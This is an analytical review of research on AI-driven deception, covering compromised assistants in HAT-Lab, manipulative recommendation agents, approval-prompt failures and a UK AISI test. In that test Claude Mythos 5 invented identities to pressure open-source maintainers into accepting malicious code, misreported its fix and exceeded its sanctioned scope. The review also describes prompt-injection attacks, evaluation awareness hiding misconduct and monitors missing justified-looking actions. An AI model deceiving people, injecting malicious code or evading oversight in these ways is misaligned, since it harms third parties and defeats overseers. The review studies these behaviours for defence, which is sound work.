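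The AI may have done worse here simply because Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, as a criminal avoiding commercial services might. The tailored emails cost about three cents each.

The paper concludes that AI personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but this is probably an overestimate. The tailored emails went only to staff with information about themselves online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. Among staff with information online, about 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the generic human one. Compared with those rates, the tailored emails were roughly one and a half to two times as effective. This estimate is rough because each of those comparison groups had only about 300 people and the emails also differed in subject.

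Staff with the longest online profiles clicked on about 6% of the AI-tailored emails, compared with about 12% for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer messages when given long profiles. It may also be that people with a prominent online presence receive more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

### From a click to a workplace

None of these email experiments measured how many people would enter a password. In the university study, anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise, so nobody had the chance to type a password or notice that the address was wrong. The click rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of recipients of those emails who would have given away a password, and the true figure could be far lower.

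How much lower matters a great deal to an employer. If each of *n* employees independently makes a mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In a company of 50 people, a generic email with a 4% click rate has an 87% chance of getting at least one click. A tailored email with a 10% click rate has a chance of more than 99%. Personalisation therefore makes little difference to whether anyone clicks, but it can make a larger difference to whether anyone gives away a password. If one clicker in ten enters a password, personalisation more than doubles the chance of losing at least one, from 18% to 39%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the experiments provide no better estimate.

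The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Colleagues who sit together can warn one another, which lowers the risk after the first report, but they can also reassure one another that a message is genuine.

The university's staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful than usual. The researchers had their emails bypass the spam filter, but this made little difference because the filter caught only one of 3,949 in a test. Czybik and colleagues mention another trial, with 36,699 recipients, in which click rates for AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly at smaller companies. Rates vary so much between workplaces that an employer can't use a figure from one of these papers as a forecast. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the effect of a warning on the secretaries, are more likely to apply elsewhere.

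Employees may also behave differently when the request comes from an assistant they already use. Nearly all the callers and senders in these experiments were strangers, and even Zhan and colleagues' participants had never used the chatbot they were given. An employee who refuses a stranger can carry on working, but if the assistant that handles her email says it needs her password to continue, refusing may leave her own task unfinished.

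## How often do people notice that their own assistant is misleading them?

People can refuse a dishonest request from their own assistant only if they notice that something is wrong with it. To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (the Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which people do realistic tasks with an assistant that the researchers have secretly compromised. They report that after an ordinary one-time warning, only 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd and 2.7% worked out what had happened. Noticing is probably rare, but flaws in the experiment make the exact rates unreliable, and the 8.6% is not really a share of participants.

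### Nine tasks with a compromised assistant

The 303 participants came from Prolific. About 87% used language models frequently or every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, so they should have been better prepared than the general public. Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The instructions described the task, such as picking the best job applicant. The assistants ran on GPT-4o. In tests before the study, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so almost everybody faced a real deception in every task.

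In the mail task, participants asked the assistant to help them review and answer messages in a simulated inbox. One message, from an attacker, contained instructions for the assistant. The assistant collected personal details from the other emails, sent them to the attacker, and deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. Afterwards, participants had little to notice except a missing message.

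In one of the coding tasks, participants received the files of an open-source program and asked the assistant how to add a software package (ready-made code) to it. The researchers had planted a false developer guide among the documents the assistant consulted. The assistant followed the guide and recommended a malicious package whose name resembled a genuine one. This time the evidence stayed on the screen, and a careful programmer could have looked up the package before installing it.

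The other attacks varied considerably in harm. One put an odd German spelling into a cover letter, another made a patient's depression questionnaire look far more alarming than it was, and a third added $10 to one taxi company's fares to make its rival look cheaper.

Li and colleagues compared three warnings, showing each participant only one. Some got a single notice at the start, like a cookie banner. Others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every reply. The rest got an alert that interrupted their work whenever the assistant's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before going on.

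A questionnaire about each task asked whether the participant had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. To count as identifying the attack, a participant also had to describe correctly what had gone wrong.

### What the warnings changed

The reminder raised the noticing rate from 8.6% to 20.0%, and the interrupting alert raised it to 25.0%. The rate of correct identification was 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. The notice did badly partly because people overlooked it. Only 24% of those who got it confirmed seeing it.

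The alert helped much more on some tasks than on others. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web-search task in which the assistant invented its citations. It reached only 15% for the taxi fares and the mail assistant. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. Rereading a letter takes a minute, whereas checking a fare means finding the competitor's real price elsewhere.

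That explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. The mail assistant had deleted the evidence, so even a participant who responded to the alert by searching the inbox for an hour might have found nothing. Only about 20 people saw the alert on each task, so 15% is three people and 50% is ten. About 18 of 40 responses counted as noticing on the two easier tasks, compared with 6 of 40 on the two harder ones. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but the samples are too small to rank individual tasks.

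An experiment with no attacker also suggests that visible traces affect whether people notice a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran checks that were too general to reveal the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it", and a careful attacker will avoid errors that alert people in this way.

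HAT-Lab participants who missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more, particularly if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional who had noticed nothing said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such participants took a warning as a sign of a well-run system. They had seen a safeguard at work and noticed no harm, so the warning reassured them about an assistant that was deceiving them. Interpreting a warning this way isn't foolish, because a company that warns its customers may well be more careful than one that doesn't.

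The pleasantness ratings fit this reading. Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed it gave 3.96. Li and colleagues take the high ratings as evidence that users value being interrupted, but the people the alert failed to help gave the higher ratings. A company that chooses between warnings by asking customers which they like could easily pick a less effective one.

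### Six ways of missing an attack

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues distilled six patterns of thought that lead people to miss an attack:

- Task-focused tunnelling: people concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for security. One participant missed the risk alerts because of being "more focused on solving problems".
- Partial verification: people check the first few results and accept the rest if those are right.
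- Utility override: people see the risk but put up with it because the agent saves so much work.
- Transparency preference: people read a warning as proof that the system is trustworthy, as the IT professional did.
- Algorithmic adherence: people assume that an agent that does its job well must also be safe, and leave the judgement to it.
- Vigilance degradation: people check less after good experiences. A teacher who used to think AI needed double or triple checking decided that "this was just fine".

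The last pattern is close to automation complacency. Partial verification is a sensible way to sample work that contains only accidental errors. The list helps in thinking about what a warning has to overcome, but it is weaker as a finding because the paper quotes examples of the patterns without counting how many people showed each one. Li and colleagues also describe an escalation in which people find the assistant useful, check it less and finally surrender to it completely, but isolated comments from a 40-minute session can't show anyone passing through those stages.

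Li and colleagues also report an "awareness-action gap", concluding that people know which tasks are risky but fail to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the attack on the depression questionnaire as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the sample questionnaire in the paper tells participants about the manipulation before asking how severe it is. If the other questionnaires did the same, the rating shows what participants thought after they were told about the attack, and they had no earlier awareness to act on.

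### Can the HAT-Lab figures be trusted?

The group sizes in the paper are inconsistent. The method section lists 101, 103 and 99 people for the notice, the reminder and the alert, while the results list 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the second set, but only as shares of tasks. In a group of 60, 17.2% would be 10.3 people, but with three tasks each it matches 31 of 180 tasks. Likewise, 8.6% matches 47 of the 549 tasks done by people who saw the one-time notice.

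"8.6% of participants" should read "8.6% of tasks". Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed at least one of their three attacks.

The unequal groups also weaken the comparison between warnings. Balanced random assignment wouldn't produce groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the researchers ran most of the one-time-notice group first and added the others later, in which case the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

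A more basic problem is that every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack, so we don't know how often people would have reported something "unusual" about an honest assistant. Someone who found a cover letter clumsy, or who answered "unsure" out of caution, counts as having noticed. The alert makes this worse, because a participant who answers "yes" after seeing it may only be remembering the warning. Correct identification is the safer measure, since it requires a description of the attack. People correctly identified the attack in fewer than one task in 30 with the notice and about one in six with the alert.

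Another flaw could have the opposite effect. If participants filled in each questionnaire straight after its task, the question about severity told them that the first assistant had been compromised before they began the second. That would have made them more suspicious than people normally are, so people in everyday use might notice even less.

All of these rates come from what people reported afterwards. Li and colleagues treat an unnoticed attack as one that "got through", but a participant can miss the inflated fare and still choose the more expensive taxi, or notice an odd spelling and send the letter anyway. HAT-Lab logged participants' actions, so its logs could in principle show how many took the harmful step, which matters more to a defender than how many felt uneasy.

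The alert also assumes software that already suspects the attack. In HAT-Lab it appeared when the output was suspicious, whereas a real detector would miss some attacks and interrupt some harmless work. If a detector catches a share *d* of attacks, and people facing the attacks it misses do no better than those who saw only the notice, the overall rate of correct identification is

*d* × 17.2% + (1 − *d*) × 2.7%

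A detector that catches half of all attacks would give about 10%. If the software classifies an action as malicious with fairly high confidence, it could hold the action back instead of asking a person who will probably misjudge it.

### Experts and sceptics

Li and colleagues also describe an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed attacks less often than everyone else. With the one-time notice, experts noticed attacks in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) and others in 33 of 342 (9.6%). If the two groups were equally observant, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.24). Experts also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but combining all three warning groups only lowers p to about 0.17. Both calculations favor finding a difference, because they treat three tasks by the same person as independent.

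The experts may also have faced a different mix of attacks, since the set with both coding tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. The difference is therefore not reliable, and HAT-Lab can fairly be read as finding no sign that technical expertise protected people. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, by contrast, experience clearly helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions. HAT-Lab participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less often than those with less education (4.6% against 10.7%, p = 0.003). Chance is a poor explanation for that gap, but such a degree need not involve any knowledge of software.

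Confidence made no difference. Participants who were confident of spotting AI problems noticed 8.0% of attacks, and the less confident noticed 8.9%.

It is less clear whether scepticism protects people. Those who trusted an assistant's output little during a task noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. But they reported this trust after the task, and someone who has just spotted a false citation will naturally say they trusted the answer less. The results for trust measured before the experiment are mixed. People who noticed at least one attack had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5), but a different analysis in the same paper found that initial trust was not predictive.

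### Assistants that steer a choice

An assistant can also mislead its user by pushing them towards a choice that suits somebody else. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people everyday problems that were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included a suspiciously cheap one sold only by pre-order and one with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

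Some participants had a neutral agent, some had an agent with a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and some had an agent with both the hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the hidden-goal agent and 59.6% with the agent that also had the tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the hidden-goal agent, without explaining the difference.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%, in the same order. The effect is large even with the abstract's figures, although the choices were hypothetical.

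The list of tactics added almost nothing to the agent's influence on decisions, but it seems to have made the agent easier to spot. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask participants about hidden motives, but some mentioned them in their comments. In the financial problems, nobody mentioned them about the neutral agent, compared with 13.2% for the agent with a hidden goal and 28.9% for the one that also had the tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, and those differences could be due to chance. Some people will have kept their suspicions to themselves, so these rates are minimums. Unlike HAT-Lab, this experiment included an honest agent for comparison, and almost nobody suggested that it had hidden motives.

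Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested newer models and offered participants a real reward. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who saw no bias scored zero.

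| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

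Talking to a chatbot had little effect by itself on the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but a chatbot instructed to persuade more than doubled it. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did so when it also hid its purpose. Hiding its purpose reduced the chatbot's influence by about 20 points.

These results also allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate missing from HAT-Lab. The published figures imply that about 10–12% of shoppers reported bias even when the shop only placed sponsored books first. Some of those shoppers may have been right, since that placement was a mild form of steering. Still, the 8.6% in HAT-Lab is no higher, and much of it could be the ordinary suspicion people express about any system.

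The labels show that people can know about an influence and still not resist it. Shoppers who were warned in advance and saw "Sponsored" beside the books chose those books almost as often, and the 5.7-point drop could be due to chance. Velez and colleagues' chatbot also succeeded in persuading people, even though they could see that it was trying to.

Checking the chatbot's facts wouldn't have helped much either, because it rarely made anything up. The tactics most closely linked to its success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every fact they hear is true. The harm here was slight, since the catalogue came from readers' lists of the decade's best books, and a shopper may have enjoyed the sponsored book just as much. When the researchers revealed the steering,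 only about 5% of shoppers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot switched from keeping their book to taking a dollar.

A model's influence also depends on the subject of the decision. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance test, people divided a pretend sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to the model, which covertly argued for one of the funds, while others read cards slanted the same way. Those who talked to the model were significantly more likely to stake a small bonus on their plan afterwards than those who read the cards. In a similar test with food supplements, talking to the model made no significant difference to whether people gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the product.

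Staking the bonus shows people's faith in their own plan, whichever fund it favours, so it measures manipulation only indirectly. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in changes of mind about the funds or in staking money between a model instructed to use manipulative tactics and one given only the goal and instructions not to deceive. As in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, a covert goal seems to have been enough without instructions to manipulate.

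*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites a hiring experiment in which people saw recommendations from a racially biased AI. They chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. The 90% figure is the most extreme result, so the typical effect was probably smaller. A hidden note in a résumé, like the one in HAT-Lab's hiring task, could exploit the same deference to favour one applicant.

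Doctors often have good reason to follow the cues that mislead them. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, a system that searches the literature. Its answers were right 92.9% of the time when physicians judged that at least one citation supported the answer, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. Relying on citations is therefore a good habit with an honest system, but it becomes a weakness when someone else controls the citations, as in HAT-Lab's web-search task.

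Physicians can also do much better than the advice they get. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommended treatments, but physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of these cases. Physicians with the AI actually chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

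Physicians who saw the advice chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians working alone, and the effect was about as strong when the advice was poor. But many others adjusted a poor recommendation slightly, for example by giving a little more or less fluid, and the result was often a better choice. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the list was bad, they chose treatments on it in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for physicians working alone. Physicians apparently found it harder to overcome a warning against a good option than a recommendation of a mediocre one, much as with the books.

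Sivaraman and colleagues' system made unintentional mistakes, and its wrong answers were often close enough to a good one for an expert to repair. An attacker has no reason to keep a wrong answer that close to a good one. A user also can't make a small correction to a request to sign in again, because they either enter the password or don't.

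## Do agents deceive people to gain access without being told to?

The assistants in HAT-Lab misled people because researchers had compromised them. An agent can also deceive people when no attacker is involved. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had invented several people to persuade a stranger to accept malicious code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

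### Instructed, instrumental and mistaken deception

Deception is instructed when someone tells the agent to mislead, for example through instructions an attacker hides in an email. It is instrumental when nobody tells the agent to mislead, but it does so because that helps it reach its goal. An agent can also misreport its work by mistake, for instance by saying it sent a message after misreading an error notice as a confirmation. People often call this deception too, although the false report serves no purpose.

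To tell the three apart, an investigator can first check the agent's instructions for a request to mislead. If there is none, the investigator can look at the pattern of errors. An agent that misreads notices should sometimes report a failure when it has succeeded, whereas instrumental falsehoods all help the agent complete its task. A single case, such as the Replit agent's false report about the deleted database, may not be enough to decide.

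Filtering hostile instructions out of incoming mail reduces instructed deception, but it doesn't prevent deception by an agent whose only instruction is its user's request, because there is no hostile instruction to remove.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known early case of an AI model deceiving someone to reach a goal comes from OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested the model before its release, wanted to know whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker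 that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 did less on its own than many retellings suggest. It had no browsing tool, so a researcher carried out its commands on the website. The researchers had also set up the task to explore what the model could do. But OpenAI's account mentions no instruction to lie, so the excuse seems to have come from the model. One conversation selected for publication can't show how often this would happen. Researchers now test more systematically how AI systems answer questions like the worker's. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists RealityTest, a June 2026 benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked, in five languages and in text and speech.

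### The UK AISI incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute did 122 runs with seven models on two simulated computer networks. In each run, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. Mythos 5 was the agent in 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It searched GitHub for a project whose software the machine might download, since malicious code accepted into that project could reach the machine, a method known as a supply-chain attack. It chose a project whose developers had no connection with the test.

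Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer, one of the people who run it, has to accept the change. Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code, researched the maintainers, and used fake identities to press one of them to approve it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problems an "honest mistake", pretended to have fixed them, and tried to add the malicious code again. Constantin also quotes it telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair."

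The maintainer refused the change. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agents' unsanctioned activity had continued since 25 July because the institute had general security monitoring but nothing built to watch the agents as they worked. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*.

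UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. UK AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, though it says some had a limited effect. It also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

In six of the other eight Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, XenoSpectrum reports. Mythos 5 also tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Guessing passwords is ordinary in a hacking exercise, so those guesses are little evidence of how an agent would behave when handling someone's email. The attempted login is more worrying because the account belonged to someone outside the exercise.

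The incident is relevant because the agent resorted to deception when it needed a person's approval to continue with its chosen approach to a task. It is not strictly a case of an agent exploiting human trust in AI, because the fake identities did not rely on anyone trusting an AI agent.

### How unusual were the test conditions?

UK AISI had given the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

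In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. According to Anthropic's analysis, this made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. An impossible task probably pushes an agent towards forbidden methods, but UK AISI found the same kind of behaviour in some runs with the correct instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

UK AISI says that these conditions do not reflect how companies offer such models to the public. That is true, but they are closer to what Mythos 5's customers get. The model is available by invitation only, for defensive security work, and lacks the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

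### Telling the model that its target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it attacked them only because it misunderstood the situation, correcting the misunderstanding should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When an agent's work grows too long for the model to take in at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers returned to the point in the original run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added up to 16 facts to that summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. The researchers let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program with no internet access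 imitated the replies from GitHub and other services.

Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but this did not stop it from attacking.

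A plain ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. A ban might work better in the user's instructions, where an agent would normally find one, than in a summary of earlier work.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked, yet said when asked that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

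Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning leaned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one that appeared in the models' answers supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite view.

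This makes the line between mistaken and instrumental deception less clear. Mythos 5's fake identities were plainly instrumental. Its statements that the maintainer was simulated were errors, but they consistently suited the task.

### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target that the rules allowed. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. When a model held back, they looked at its written reasoning for why.

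| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
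| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's attacked more with each release. GPT-5.5's score of zero is not very reassuring, since a model stopped by practical obstacles might go further once it is more capable.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because in 89% of its runs the model's reasoning included the correct statement that the replies it was getting were fabricated. The model might behave differently on the real internet, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

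The low figures for Anthropic's newer models may instead understate misconduct. These models much more often raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment, which means whether a model reliably acts as intended and keeps within its limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that detects such a test may avoid misconduct because of it, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement this explains.

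cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The share was 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

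### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as UK AISI. The company confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Constantin quotes Anthropic's verdict, "a serious failure of alignment."

Anthropic and UK AISI each found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Anthropic models attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, whereas UK AISI says that the newer models may have attacked less only because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be partly true. UK AISI's caution seems right for now, because a test that the model recognises would give the same result under either explanation.

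The teams shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also due to review the transcripts.

Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that case and three others. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude therefore had some reason to treat its targets as simulated. In the UK AISI test, internet access was a deliberate part of the set-up.

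### What follows for an ordinary assistant

To judge whether misconduct in a test matters for real use, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise outside the test and whether the model would behave the same way.

Parts of this situation are common. An assistant may have a long task, internet access and an obstacle that only a person can remove, such as needing a manager to approve an expensive flight. A hacking filter might well stop malicious code, but there is no obvious reason it would stop a polite message falsely telling the travel desk that the manager has already agreed.

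Whether an assistant would send that message is much less certain. UK AISI's experiments all concern hacking challenges, where agents are assigned to break into things, and the institute says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for comparable incidents and found only the four it had already identified, which is some evidence that they are rare. But the transcripts came from sources such as internal testing and training, where many agents had no internet access and so could not have deceived an outsider.

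An experiment closer to everyday work would give an assistant an office task that it can finish without a password or a manager's approval, then count how often it asks for the password anyway or falsely says it has the approval. In a second version, the task would require the approval and the manager would refuse it. UK AISI's attack rates can't substitute for either count.

The replays suggest that a company should explicitly tell its agents not to impersonate anyone or claim an approval they don't have, since a ban reduced attacks and facts about the victim did not. There were still three attacks in 25 samples with the ban, so the company also needs to limit what the agents can do. Asking an agent whether its plan would hurt anybody is a poor safeguard, because Mythos 5 often answered correctly and attacked anyway.

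Reading the agent's reasoning is of limited help. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The GitHub maintainer could inspect the proposed code, which was better evidence than the agent's explanation.

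## Does asking a person to approve each action protect them?

People who use AI agents have to decide what to allow, as did the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code, but they decide much more often and with less help. Most agents show approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse actions such as running a command or sending a file before the agent takes them. In principle, a hijacked agent can do little harm if its user refuses every harmful action.

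### What a prompt needs in order to work

An approval prompt protects people only if they read it, understand it and can check it, and only if it describes the action truthfully.

Many people never read the prompt, and others can't tell what it means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review, or lack of one, contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went through automatically, for instance because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves every command in the script.

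Even a clear approval prompt may leave out what the user needs to check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to go through supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the individual invoice lines into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the auditor the report. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to open the file, or trace how the agent made it, to find the problem.

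The description can also be false, since a hijacked agent may have written it.

### How often people approve harmful actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These figures are weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all the requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but they may often do so because they want something different rather than because they see a danger.

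Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers had none of their own files to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic reviewer. Even so, people would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often in real work for the prompts to be dependable protection.

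Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports better results from a browser game on his site, Scale X, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but some did so by blocking nearly everything. They caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8% of cases.

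We can't infer from the game how many threats people miss at work. The job was easier because about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew to look for them, but the time limit made it harder. Comparisons between types of command are more useful. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of those that reached outside the task, for instance to read a file of cloud credentials. They missed 52.5% of the threats concealed by a familiar script name, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt.

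People outside the software industry also approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the seven. Some were fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people approved. But 35% let the assistant read private messages it didn't need.

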